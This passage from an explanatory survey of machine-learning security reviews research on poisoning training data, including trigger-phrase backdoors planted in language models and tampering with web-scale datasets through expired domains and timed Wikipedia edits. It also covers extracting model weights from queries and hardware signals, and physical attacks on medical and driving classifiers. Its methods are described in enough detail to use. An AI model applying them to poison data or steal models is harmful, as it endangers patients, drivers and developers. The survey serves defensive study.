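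The largest experiment on the number of poisoned examples used language models, not classifiers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally, but 100 documents were not enough for any of them. The same 250 documents worked on the largest model even though it had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and they made up 0.00016% of its training text.

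The experiment doesn't show whether classifiers behave in the same way. If they do, a developer can't dilute the poison by collecting more photographs, and a larger collection gives an attacker more places to insert poisoned ones. A smaller experiment in the same paper is relevant to developers who start from public weights. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened. But Lohn cites a language model whose backdoor, triggered by letter combinations such as "cf", could survive retraining on new data.

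The medical evidence is limited. A memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, INSS (2026), cites a case in which small, targeted changes to biomedical data misdirected a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner. The model predicts a number, so it is not a classifier.

### Grading the attacker's knowledge

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, measured how much a poisoner loses when part of the design or data is secret. They grade an attacker on four things, whose initials give their FAIL model its name:

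- **Features:** the parts of the input that the attacker knows the classifier uses. A malware detector may combine a program's visible permissions with a reputation score that its maker never discloses.
- **Algorithm:** what the attacker knows about the learning method, including the architecture and the weights.
- **Instances:** the labelled training examples that the attacker has. These may be the developer's own, some of them, or similar ones from elsewhere.
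- **Leverage:** the features that the attacker can change. Somebody who can post on Twitter can alter a classifier's count of tweets about a software flaw, but not the flaw's entry in an official database.

StingRay, a poisoning attack built to test the model, keeps all labels correct. The attacker trains a surrogate on whatever data they have and chooses a target, such as a picture of a dog that they want the classifier to label "cat". They find a training example labelled "cat" that is close to the target and alter it slightly to resemble the target more. If the altered example would noticeably harm the surrogate's other answers, they discard it. Otherwise they add it to the training data, retrain the surrogate and check the target again. They repeat this until the surrogate mislabels the target or they reach the limit on poisoned examples.

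Suciu and colleagues first gave the attacker full knowledge and tried four tasks with three kinds of classifier:

| Task | Classifier | Average number of poisoned examples | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in small photographs | Neural network | 16 | 70% |
| Malicious Android apps | Linear | 77 | 50% |
| Which software flaws attackers will exploit | Linear | 7 | 6% |
| Which organisations will suffer a data breach | Random forest (a vote among decision trees) | 18 | 34% |

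The poisoned classifiers kept at least 97% of their normal performance, so a routine check would have raised little suspicion. The success rate on software flaws was low because the attacker could influence only the features drawn from Twitter. In the data breach task, the success rate was 63% or 5%, depending on how many features the attacker could influence. The figure for photographs probably overstates the attack's effectiveness, because the poisoned pictures were added in extra batches after the main training. A few poisoned pictures can have more effect at that stage than if they had been scattered among the 50,000 training pictures from the start.

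For the first two tasks, they then took away one kind of knowledge or leverage at a time. For this comparison, they left out the step that discards harmful examples.

| What the attacker lacks | Photographs | Android apps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 50% |
| Some features | 63–71% | 3–12% |
| The exact architecture, training method or settings | 65–67% | 33–35% |
| Part of the training set (30% of photographs, 90% of apps) | 68% | 27% |
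| Developer's own examples, partly (photographs) or wholly (apps) replaced by similar ones | 62–69% | 21–29% |
| The ability to change some features | 70–78% | 12–32% |

Secrecy made very little difference for the photographs, where the attack lost at most eight percentage points. The attack did slightly better when the attacker could change only part of each picture, perhaps because smaller changes did less damage to other answers. Suciu and colleagues concluded that a secret training set gives limited resilience. The photograph results support this, but a secret training set roughly halved the attacker's success against the malware detector.

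Their explanation for this loss is specific to poisoning. A poisoned example works partly because the genuine example it was made from is also in the training data and supports the same wrong answer. An attacker who starts from examples the developer never used loses this support, but can regain it if the exact training set is published. For an ordinary adversarial attack, the attacker needs only similar images to train a surrogate model.

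Keeping features secret protected the malware detector best, but this is little help to the developer of a retinal classifier, because anyone can guess that its features are the pixels of a photograph. The finding about leverage is easier to apply. If the classifier also used, say, a blood test result sent directly by a laboratory, a person who could tamper only with photographs would control less of the input.

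### Tampering with a public collection

StingRay assumes that the poisoned examples somehow get into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two practical ways to put them there.

Split-view poisoning exploits the way very large image collections are distributed. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from the original websites. Some of these sites' domain names have since expired, so anyone can buy them and serve different pictures to later users under the same captions. An attacker can use the published list to find which domains to buy, and needs no inside knowledge.

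At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control over at least 0.01% of the pictures in each of ten collections. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. Older collections are easier to poison because more of their domains have expired, but even COYO-700M, with 747 million pictures, was vulnerable on the day of its release. Gathering its addresses had taken nearly a year, and by then $1,000 would have bought control over 0.1% of its pictures. To find out whether anyone still downloaded these collections, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

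Researchers tested a poisoning attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, which no one else used. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the collection, and used the altered copy to train a CLIP model, which matches pictures with captions. Used as a classifier, the model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of the attacks. In a second test, the attack made a filter for explicit images flag a chosen picture more than 90% of the time.

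Frontrunning poisoning suits an attacker who can change a page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia forbids automated copying of its live pages and offers complete snapshots instead. For the English edition, the snapshot program starts on the 1st and 20th of each month and goes through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a particular article, usually to within half an hour. If the attacker edits the article just before then, the snapshot keeps the malicious edit even if editors soon remove it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get an edit into 6.5% of English articles this way, though they expected editing limits and account bans to keep the real share lower. This mostly affects language models, since they train on Wikipedia's text.

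Neither method works well against a typical medical collection. If a hospital or a competition website distributes the photographs themselves as one file, an attacker has no expired domains to buy. The developer of a medical classifier is more exposed through pre-training, if they start from public weights trained on pictures from the web.

### Who can find the poison

Opponents of secrecy can fairly reply that many people can check public data, as Carlini and colleagues did. They searched two collections for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. They found one, whose new owner was showing advertisements, and no sign that anyone had ever carried out the attack. Since then, according to INSS, the Russian-linked Pravda Network has placed manipulated content in several language editions of Wikipedia, from which it could reach language models.

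Maintainers can also repair a public collection for all its users. After a warning from the researchers, the maintainers of six collections published hashes of their pictures, and the most widely used download program gained an option to check them. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Checking hashes stops split-view poisoning completely, but it also discards many pictures. For one collection from 2018, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million pictures were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched the original hash. A user who accepts only matching pictures loses the rest, most of which had probably changed for harmless reasons such as resizing. Three collections released after the warning had no hashes.

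Hashes also cannot reveal poison that was in the collection from the start, and inspecting the examples may not reveal it either. Suciu and colleagues built poisoned Android apps from harmless ones and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs. Of the poisoned versions whose original app still passed as harmless, 89% passed too. A defence that measures how much each training example harms accuracy found none of the poisoned apps in the attacks they tested. They could not try this defence on the photographs because it would have meant training more than 50,000 networks.

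Keeping a training set private stops strangers who buy domain names from poisoning it, but an employee, a contractor or a hacker still could, and no outsider would be able to notice. Lohn describes a comparable case in ordinary software. Attackers broke into Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, and added their own password to its closed code, where it went unnoticed for two years. Flaws can go unnoticed in public code too. OpenSSL, an encryption program whose code anyone could read, had a flaw that exposed private data for years before somebody found it.

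Lohn proposes a repository of data, models and software that have been assessed for safety, and urges the US government to support the culture of sharing. Lohn also criticizes machine learning software for often omitting hashes or using MD5, which researchers had broken some 15 years earlier. A developer can follow much of this advice alone by downloading a public dataset once, checking it and training only on that copy.

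### Ordinary photographs in place of patients' images

Another argument for keeping medical images private is that many methods for attacking a finished classifier need images of the kind it classifies, and patients' scans are hard to get. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, tested this argument with universal perturbations. These are fixed patterns that each cause errors when added to many different images, so the attacker doesn't have to compute a new alteration for each patient.

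The attack targeted classifiers for skin lesions, optical coherence tomography scans (cross-sections of the retina) and pneumonia on chest X-rays. All had started from ImageNet weights. The method begins with an empty pattern and adds it to an ordinary photograph, such as one of a dog or a car. It then uses the classifier's gradient to find a small change that makes the classifier mislabel the photograph, and adds this change to the pattern. It repeats these steps over 100,000 photographs to produce the final pattern. The pattern's magnitude was at most 4% of that of an average image for skin lesions and X-rays, and 8% for the retinal scans, which made it almost invisible.

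The patterns also worked on medical images. The table shows how often the most common architecture in the study, Inception V3, gave the answer that the attacker wanted:

| Answer the attacker wanted | Pattern from medical images | Pattern from ImageNet | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin: melanoma | 97.1% | 97.1% | 14.5% |
| Retina: abnormal vessel growth | 99.3% | 99.2% | 26.5% |
| Chest X-ray: normal | 99.3% | 97.6% | 55.7% |
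| Chest X-ray: pneumonia | 97.8% | 60.0% | 45.0% |

The X-ray row for "normal" matters most for patients, because half of the test images showed pneumonia and the classifier missed nearly all of those cases. However, patterns made from ordinary photographs did not always work. With VGG16, another architecture, the ImageNet pattern for melanoma succeeded only 10.5% of the time, about as often as random noise. Patterns made from medical images were also clearly stronger than those from ordinary photographs when the attacker wanted any wrong answer.

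Pre-training explains part of the weakness. Minagi and colleagues trained the same architecture from random weights and doubled the permitted size of the pattern. The ImageNet pattern then changed the classifier's answer for 50.0% of skin images, while a pattern from medical images changed it for 92.7%. On X-rays the figures were 22.2% and 45.9%, and on retinal scans both were about 75%. Without pre-training, the skin classifier's accuracy also fell from 87.7% to 79.2%, but the accuracy of the other two classifiers barely fell.

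Withholding patients' images is therefore weak protection for a classifier whose weights are public. The experiment doesn't show the same for a classifier with secret weights, because computing the pattern requires the gradient, which is calculated from the weights. Minagi and colleagues thought an attacker might be able to estimate the weights, since many medical classifiers start from the same few public networks, but they didn't test this.

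## What an attacker can recover when nothing is published

A developer who publishes nothing still has to let somebody use the classifier. An attacker may learn about its weights from its answers, which all depend on them, or from signals the hardware gives off while running it. If a product works offline, the weights are stored inside it. How much an attacker can learn depends mostly on access, which ranges from submitting pictures to taking a device apart.

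### Finding an adversarial example by trial and error

An attacker who wants one photograph misclassified does not need the weights. If the classifier returns a score, such as a probability of disease, the attacker can raise one pixel value slightly, submit the photograph again and see how the score changes. Dividing the change in the score by the change in the pixel value approximates one entry of the gradient. For a colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels, the whole gradient takes 786,433 queries, one for each value and one for the original, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

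Finding a rough direction takes far fewer queries. The attacker can change thousands of values at once in a random pattern, keep the change if the score moves the right way, and try another pattern if it doesn't.

If the classifier returns only a label, small changes to the photograph usually reveal nothing, because the label stays the same. The attacker can instead start from a picture that gets the desired answer, such as one of a healthy eye, and blend it with the photograph of the diseased eye. By halving the interval with each query, the attacker can find where the label changes in ten queries, to within a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures. The attacker then tries small steps along this boundary to get closer to the original photograph.

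*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) takes query counts for 11 such attacks from an earlier review. Two attacks needed fewer than 100 queries, eight needed between 100 and 1,000, and one needed more. These counts are the lowest reported for each attack, and they cover both attacks that use scores and attacks that use only labels. The operators of a website that filters uploaded pictures might not notice a thousand queries, but a thousand nearly identical photographs of one eye would be hard to explain in an eye clinic.

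### Copying a simple classifier from its scores

An attacker who plans many attacks may prefer to copy the classifier. Once the copy is made, the attacker can use it to compute any number of adversarial examples without querying the original again.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how little this can take for simple classifiers. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, like the earlier linear example, and turns the total into a probability:

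f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + β))

Here x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights and β a constant. The formula can be rearranged to

w · x + β = ln( f(x) / (1 − f(x)) )

The attacker knows both x and f(x), so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. A classifier with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 suitable queries determine them all. The 10,000-pixel classifier in the earlier example would take 10,001 queries if it returned a probability in this way, regardless of how many photographs the developer collected to train it.

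Tramèr and colleagues used queries to copy models in their own accounts on Amazon and BigML, two online services that trained and hosted classifiers for customers. Copying a classifier of handwritten digits on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Copying a decision tree on BigML required a different method and took 4,013 queries and 35 minutes. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At the lowest price Google then charged for such queries, $0.50 per thousand, either attack would have cost about two dollars or less.

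All the large services in the study returned precise scores. When attackers received only labels, they needed up to 100 times as many queries, but their copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

A copy can also reveal training data that the developer kept private. With 41,216 queries, the researchers made a close copy of a face recognition model and used it to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people it had been trained on. Reconstructing all 40 from the original model would have taken about 800,000 queries. But the method produces a typical picture of each class, which was a portrait in this case because each class was one person. A retinal classifier's classes are "healthy" and "diseased", so the same method would at best produce a typical diseased eye, not a particular patient's.

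### Solving for the weights of a neural network

Neural networks are harder to copy because their equations are not linear. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for copying networks with one hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output). A common type of unit adds a · max(0, w · x + b) to the score, so it adds nothing until w · x + b rises above zero.

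The attacker varies the input along a straight line and looks for kinks in the score, which occur where a unit switches on or off. The unit adds a · wⱼ to the slope for input j on one side of the kink and nothing on the other, so the difference between the two slopes is a · wⱼ. Dividing the result for one input by the result for another gives the ratio of their weights. The attacker doesn't need a itself, because doubling w and b and halving a would leave every answer unchanged. Further queries determine the sign of each unit's weights, and the attacker can then recover the last layer by solving a set of linear equations.

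The table shows how the number of queries grows. The first two targets are from Tramèr and colleagues, and the other two are from Jagielski and colleagues. All four classifiers returned scores.

| Target | Weights | Queries | Same label as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 650 | 650 | 100% |
| Small neural network, survey data | 2,225 | 11,125 | 99.96% |
| One hidden layer, digits | 12,500 | about 150,000 | 100% |
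| One hidden layer, digits | 100,000 | about 1.2 million | 99.98% |

Jagielski and colleagues then improved the method for larger networks and used the copies to compute adversarial examples. The original network also misclassified every one of these examples.

The attack needs about 12 queries per weight. At that rate, a retinal classifier with 25 million weights would take 300 million queries, or nearly a year at ten queries a second. Even that estimate is optimistic for the attacker, because the method doesn't work on deeper networks. It also requires raw scores at full arithmetic precision. A developer can stop it by returning only labels, whether or not the design is public.

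Cryptographers have since taken up the problem, because recovering a network's weights from its outputs resembles recovering a secret key. Some of their attacks need only the predicted labels. The boundary between two classes bends wherever a unit switches on or off, and the attacker works out the weights from these bends. In 2025 it seemed doubtful that such attacks would work on large networks. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, pointed out that some units are on for almost every input. An attacker who never sees such a unit switch off can't recover its weights directly, and finding an input that switches it off becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper. Ito and colleagues proposed a way to work around these units.

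In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo reported in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* what they believe is the first complete extraction of trained deep networks using only their output labels. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units and classified small pictures of digits or clothes. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of inputs, but these inputs were random noise rather than pictures. The attacker had to know the architecture and be able to submit any numbers as input, whereas an ordinary image file holds only whole numbers from 0 to 255.

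Other recent work removes some of these obstacles. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) recovered both the weights and the architecture of convolutional networks. These networks, the usual kind for images, apply the same small filters to every patch of a picture. The recovered weights are zero outside a patch, so their pattern reveals the size and spacing of the filters. The method found the exact architecture of every network they tested. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports a speed-up of several orders of magnitude for label-only attacks, including one on LeNet-5, a small digit-reading network from the 1990s.

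A retinal classifier is still far larger than LeNet-5 or a network with 16 units per layer. But the attacks have improved quickly, and a device approved today may be in use for a decade, so its developer can't assume that attacks that fail on large networks now will keep failing over that time.

### Training a copy on the answers

An approximate copy of a large classifier is more realistic than an exact one. The attacker submits pictures to the classifier, records its answers and uses them as labels to train the copy. Jagielski and colleagues did this to an image classifier with 193 million weights, which its developer had trained on a billion private Instagram photographs. They submitted ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures. The original classifier's answer was among the copy's top five labels for 96.2% of test pictures.

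The same network trained on ImageNet's public labels reached 95.1% without querying the secret model, so most of the resemblance came from learning the same task. The secret model's answers added about one percentage point, which suggests that an attacker with good public data has little need to query the target.

An attacker who has pictures but no labels gains more from queries. In a test on small photographs of house numbers, the attacker had the developer's 73,257 training pictures without their labels, and a training method that could learn from unlabelled pictures. With 250 queries, the attacker produced a copy that was 95.8% accurate, compared with 97.4% for the original. A copy trained only on the 250 labelled pictures reached 79.3%, and 4,000 queries raised that to 94.3%. So a developer who publishes training pictures but withholds their labels may save an attacker thousands of queries.

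Copies of this kind do not reproduce all of the original's mistakes. In another experiment, using pictures of clothes, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the exact training set and settings. The copy agreed with the original on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures but only 67.1% of adversarial ones. Using the same random numbers as the original raised these figures to 93.7% and 73.6%. The remaining difference came from tiny variations in how graphics processors do arithmetic. Publishing everything except the weights therefore doesn't let an outsider rebuild the same classifier. It can still be enough for an attack, because a picture can fool both the copy and the original even if they give it different wrong labels.

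### Signals from the hardware

An attacker who owns a device can observe it while it runs. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019) considers a computer with a graphics processor, the kind of hardware many driver assistance systems used at the time. The attacker monitors the connections to the memory and sees which addresses the processor reads and writes, and when. The attack works without seeing the data, so encrypting the data doesn't prevent it.

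An attacker can infer the architecture from this traffic because each kind of layer has a typical running time and moves a typical amount of data. When one layer reads from an address that an earlier layer wrote to, the two are connected. The amount of data a layer writes indicates the size of its output. Many layers look alike on these measures, so Hu and colleagues borrowed a technique from speech recognition, where a program identifies an unclear word from the words around it. They trained a program on 8,500 randomly generated networks to recognise likely sequences of layers. On seven well-known architectures, its error rate ranged from just under 2% to about 13%.

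The researchers obtained the memory traffic from Nvidia's profiling software rather than from a probe attached to a real device, so their data was presumably cleaner than a physical measurement. The program tolerated some noise, though. With random errors of 30% in the amounts of data, its error rate rose from 8% to 16%.

They then used a recovered architecture to attack a classifier built on ResNet18. The attacker trained surrogates and tried to make the target give one particular wrong answer:

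| Surrogates' architecture | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Other families | 14.6–25.5% |
| Same family (ResNet), other sizes | 43.0% |
| Recovered from memory traffic | 75.9% |

Knowing the architecture made a large difference here, but the surrogates included every common ResNet size except ResNet18. Because ResNet18 is a public design, an attacker could have added it as a guess and would probably have come close to 75.9% without access to the hardware. Memory traffic is most useful against unusual designs, which secrecy would otherwise protect best.

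Signals from the hardware running a classifier can also reveal its weights. Jagielski and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which Batina and others measured a microprocessor's electromagnetic emissions while it ran a small digit classifier, and recovered the classifier's weights with an average error of 0.0025. Returning only labels wouldn't prevent this attack, because it doesn't rely on the classifier's answers.

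Device makers can hide the memory addresses, but Hu and colleagues estimated that this would take up to ten times the memory traffic, too much for a graphics processor. They thought adding misleading reads and writes might be more practical.

### Weights inside the product

A classifier that has to work without a connection, such as one in a car or a portable scanner, must store its weights on the device rather than on a server. The maker can encrypt the weights, but the device normally has to decrypt them before it can run the classifier, so the key or the decrypted weights are somewhere in the hardware. An attacker who recovers the weights can carry out a white-box attack without sending any queries.

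Hu and colleagues stress that devices of the same model usually run the same network. An attacker can buy one device, take as long as needed to extract its network, and use that network to attack all the others. This kind of protection therefore lasts only until the first successful extraction. The maker can then retrain the classifier and update every device, but the old weights remain a good surrogate for the new ones.

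Much of the cost of attacking hardware or a protected file is skilled labour. If AI agents can do part of that work, a developer who relies on reverse engineering being slow and expensive will lose some protection. But agents would not give anyone physical access to a device or make a clinic's system accept more photographs.

### Who can query a classifier in practice

Many of these attacks assume that the attacker can send the target as many pictures as they like. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry between April and July 2023 to find out how often this is true. About 15% of them worked in healthcare and 9% in the car industry or for its suppliers.

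The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8%, let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs but gave them no access to the model or its training data. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access at all. In 7.4% of cases, outsiders could submit inputs but not see the results, so an attacker could not copy the model or refine an attack by trial and error, and could only use attacks computed on a surrogate model. The model was publicly available in 7.7% of cases.

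The researchers also asked how many queries an outsider could make:

| Queries allowed | Respondents | Published trial-and-error attacks | Published copying attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No reply | 19.1% | – | – |

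Companies tend to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number, and few set a limit in the range that most published attacks need. Roughly half of respondents allowed no queries or fewer than 100, which already stops nearly all the attacks in the table. This restriction would still stop them if the architecture were public, but not if the weights were.

These figures may not hold for safety-critical systems, because Grosse and colleagues did not report access separately for each industry, and a hospital's classifier may well be less accessible than average. However, the survey counted clients with employees rather than as outsiders, and a clinic that buys a retinal classifier is a client. The ophthalmologist and the insurer's staff in the 2018 threat models may be able to submit photographs to a system that its developer would describe as closed to outsiders.

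Even so, the clinic's ordinary work limits how quickly an attacker can make queries. If the clinic photographs both eyes of 50 patients a day, the 150,000 queries used to copy the smallest of Jagielski and colleagues' networks would take more than four years. Someone who can feed image files directly into the software could make them much faster.

Nearly half the respondents (48.1%) said they took a third-party model and trained it further on their own data, while 24.3% used no third-party models. An attacker who assumes that a secret classifier was pre-trained would therefore often be right.

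| Route | Access needed | Cost | What the attacker recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | Submit images, see scores or labels | At least 100 to 1,000 queries in most published attacks | An adversarial example, no weights |
| Training a copy on answers | Submit many images, see scores or labels | 250 to 4,000 queries for small pictures, 130,000 or more for ImageNet | A classifier of similar accuracy that makes partly different mistakes |
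| Solving for weights from scores | Submit any input, see very precise scores | About 150,000 to 1.2 million queries for 12,500 to 100,000 weights | Equivalent weights, for networks with one hidden layer |
| Solving for weights from labels | Submit any input, see labels | Up to 100 times as many queries as with scores for simple models | A near-copy, so far of small networks |
| Memory traffic | Own one device | Equipment and skilled labour, no queries to identify the layers | Architecture |
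| Electromagnetic emissions | Measure the processor at close range | Equipment and skilled labour | Weights, shown for a small digit classifier |
| Copying the stored file | Own a device or program that contains the weights | Depends on the protection, paid once for all identical devices | Architecture and weights |

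## What tests on driving systems and recorded incidents show

An attacker who has a classifier's weights, published or extracted, can make it misread an image. The error causes a crash only if the software that combines many camera frames, the limits on steering, the emergency brake and the driver all fail to prevent it. Researchers have tested such attacks on a driving system whose design is entirely public and on several closed ones.

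### A dirty patch on the road

Openpilot is open-source driver assistance software that runs on a device like a dashcam. In 2020 it worked with more than 80 car models, and reviewers rated it close to the systems of Tesla and General Motors. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, attacked its lane centering. This feature finds the lane lines in the camera picture and steers between them while the driver is supposed to stay alert. The network that finds the lines outputs their shape, not a class, but an attacker can use its gradient in the same way as a classifier's.

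Steering limits make this attack harder than fooling a classifier with one photograph. The wheel on these cars can turn by at most a quarter of a degree every hundredth of a second, so fooling the network in a single camera frame moves a car travelling at 45 mph sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The attack has to work on consecutive frames, and the image in each frame depends on how far the car has already drifted.

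Sato and colleagues designed a patch that looks like a dirty road repair. It is grey, the original lane lines continue across it, and the "dirt" is always darker than the lines. They computed the pattern from camera footage of the target road. Their program used a simple model of the car's motion to predict where each steering command would take the car, then warped the footage to show the view from there. It adjusted the shades of grey to bend the car's planned path to one side in all the frames together.

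The attack was tested on 40 ten-second clips from drives in California, with one attempt to steer the car left and one to steer it right in each, for a total of 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a hazard. Between 97.5% and 100% of attacks succeeded, depending on how faint the patch was, and the car left its lane after about 0.9 seconds on average. In a survey of 100 people, fewer than 15% said they would take over the steering if they saw one of the two fainter patches 2.5 seconds before the attack took effect.

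No car ever drove over a full-size patch, however. The researchers had no private test track and could not legally use a public road, so they tested the steps separately:

| Test | Real parts | Simulated or missing parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 driving scenarios | Camera footage | Patch added digitally, car's drift calculated | Car left its lane in 97.5–100% of scenarios |
| Model road at 1:12 scale | Printed road and patch, openpilot's own camera | No moving car | Steering command of 24.5° to the left, against 23.4° planned |
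| Collisions | Openpilot's software | Road, car and traffic in a simulator | Car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck in every run |
| Toyota Camry at 28 mph | Car, brakes, cardboard boxes beside the lane | No patch, false lane lines fed into the software | Car hit the boxes in 10 of 10 runs, and in none of 10 without the attack |

The Camry had its own collision warning and automatic emergency brake. The warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the brake never engaged. This is the study's best evidence that a car's other safety equipment can fail to prevent a crash caused by a perception error, although a patch did not cause this error.

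To work reliably, the attack needed a prediction of the car's drift as well as the network's weights. Sato and colleagues also tried a simpler attack that used the same network but computed the patch for a single frame, without that prediction. With a 12-metre patch, the simpler attack never succeeded, while the full attack succeeded in 66% of scenarios. With a 36-metre patch, the rates were 50% and 100%. The motion model used for the prediction would be hard to keep secret, because it mostly needs the car's wheelbase and steering ratio, which manufacturers print in their specifications.

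The researchers couldn't test their patches on a closed competitor, so they could only try them on other versions of openpilot, whose networks had quite different architectures. On each of three versions, patches computed for that version worked at least 90% of the time. Patches computed for one version worked on another 63% of the time on average, so an attacker with the wrong version would still have a usable but less reliable attack. The study also assumes that an attacker could buy a car with closed software and reverse engineer it. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent had already done this with Tesla's Autopilot, and made it follow a false lane of white stickers on a road without lane lines.

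### Leading a car to the wrong place

Newer driving software often replaces separate steps such as lane detection with an end-to-end model, a single network that turns camera images into a planned path. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked two public research models of this kind, SimLingo and TCP, in *Beyond Crash*. They wanted to take the car to a destination the attacker chose without a crash, ideally without a passenger noticing.

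The attacker drives in front of the victim with a screen on the back of the car. Beforehand, the attacker uses the model's weights to compute five pictures, which should make the following car go straight or steer 6 or 18 degrees to either side. The program also searches for background changes that would spoil the effect and adapts the pictures to withstand them. On the road, a rear camera monitors the victim's car. If that car starts to turn back towards its own route, the screen switches to a picture that steers it the other way.

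This part of the study used only the CARLA simulator. Sun and colleagues took 13 ordinary routes and added three false routes to each, with one, two or three intersections. Both models followed 34 of the 39 false routes to the end. The attack failed more often on routes with more intersections. TCP followed all 13 of the shortest routes but only 10 of the 13 longest. Some failures had little to do with the attack, for example when the simulator crashed or a red light separated the two cars. In a separate test on one route under 14 combinations of weather and light, the attack did not fully succeed in three, two with heavy rain and one in which low sun reflected off the attacker's car.

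The researchers then tested an attacker who lacked the victim's weights. They computed the pictures on one public version of TCP and showed them to two others, which had different weights and a somewhat different architecture. The test used only four false routes. One version followed all four to the end, and the other followed two to the end and covered 89% and 79% of the remaining two. All three versions use the same type of network, a ResNet-34, to process camera images. The result is therefore stronger evidence about a car that has received a software update since the attacker copied its model than about a competitor's car.

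A physical test used two miniature cars indoors, with the front car showing pictures on a phone to the victim car behind it. The picture for "left" turned the victim's wheels by 20.5 degrees on average, although the car was programmed to drive straight. But the attacker showed the pictures in a fixed order, so the test did not include the rear-camera feedback that the simulated hijackings depended on. The study also did not test a commercial robotaxi, which may have laser sensors and detailed maps to check its camera against.

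### Thirty attempts on closed cars

Most sign recognition systems in cars are closed, and researchers had usually tested attacks on academic models. Two groups had reported successful attacks on commercial cars, but each had tried only one car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four recent car models from top-selling US brands. At the companies' request, they don't identify the four and list only five candidates: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

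One car recognised stop signs, two recognised speed limit signs and one recognised both, which gave five functions to attack. The researchers chose three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that use printed stickers to hide a sign from a recognition system. None came with public code, so the researchers rebuilt them from the papers with advice from the attacks' developers. They computed each attack on two public surrogate models, then tested all 30 combinations of function, attack and surrogate three times each on the roof of a parking garage.

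All five functions recognised clean signs every time. Of the 30 attacks, 28 had no effect in any run:

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The two exceptions worked in all three runs, and both hid a stop sign from the same car. The average over 30 combinations therefore understates the risk to that car's owner. The car's closed design did not stop an attacker who had only public models and a printer. The original success rates also did not predict which attack would work, since FTE had the highest rate and never worked. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have used an older network or tuned its network to avoid false alarms, but they could not inspect the system to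 check.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is too high because it includes every car sold by all five candidate brands, while they tested one model from each of four. They also tested only in bright afternoon sun and at 5 mph.

Attacks on other closed products have had mixed results. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on commercial image classifiers in the cloud work less well than published success rates of over 95% suggest, and attributes the gap to common mistakes in how researchers test such attacks. Zhang and colleagues, however, fooled two commercial nudity detectors every time.

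### Cars that remember signs

To find out why so many attacks had failed, Wang and colleagues parked each car, held up a clean sign for one or three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. They had stored the sign's type and location and kept them until they passed the spot, whereas ordinary tracking software keeps an object in memory for at most about three seconds.

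With this memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to fool the car at every moment when it could recognise and store the sign. Someone who wants to fake a sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose that there are n such moments during the approach and that an attack works at each with probability p, independently of the others. Then

chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

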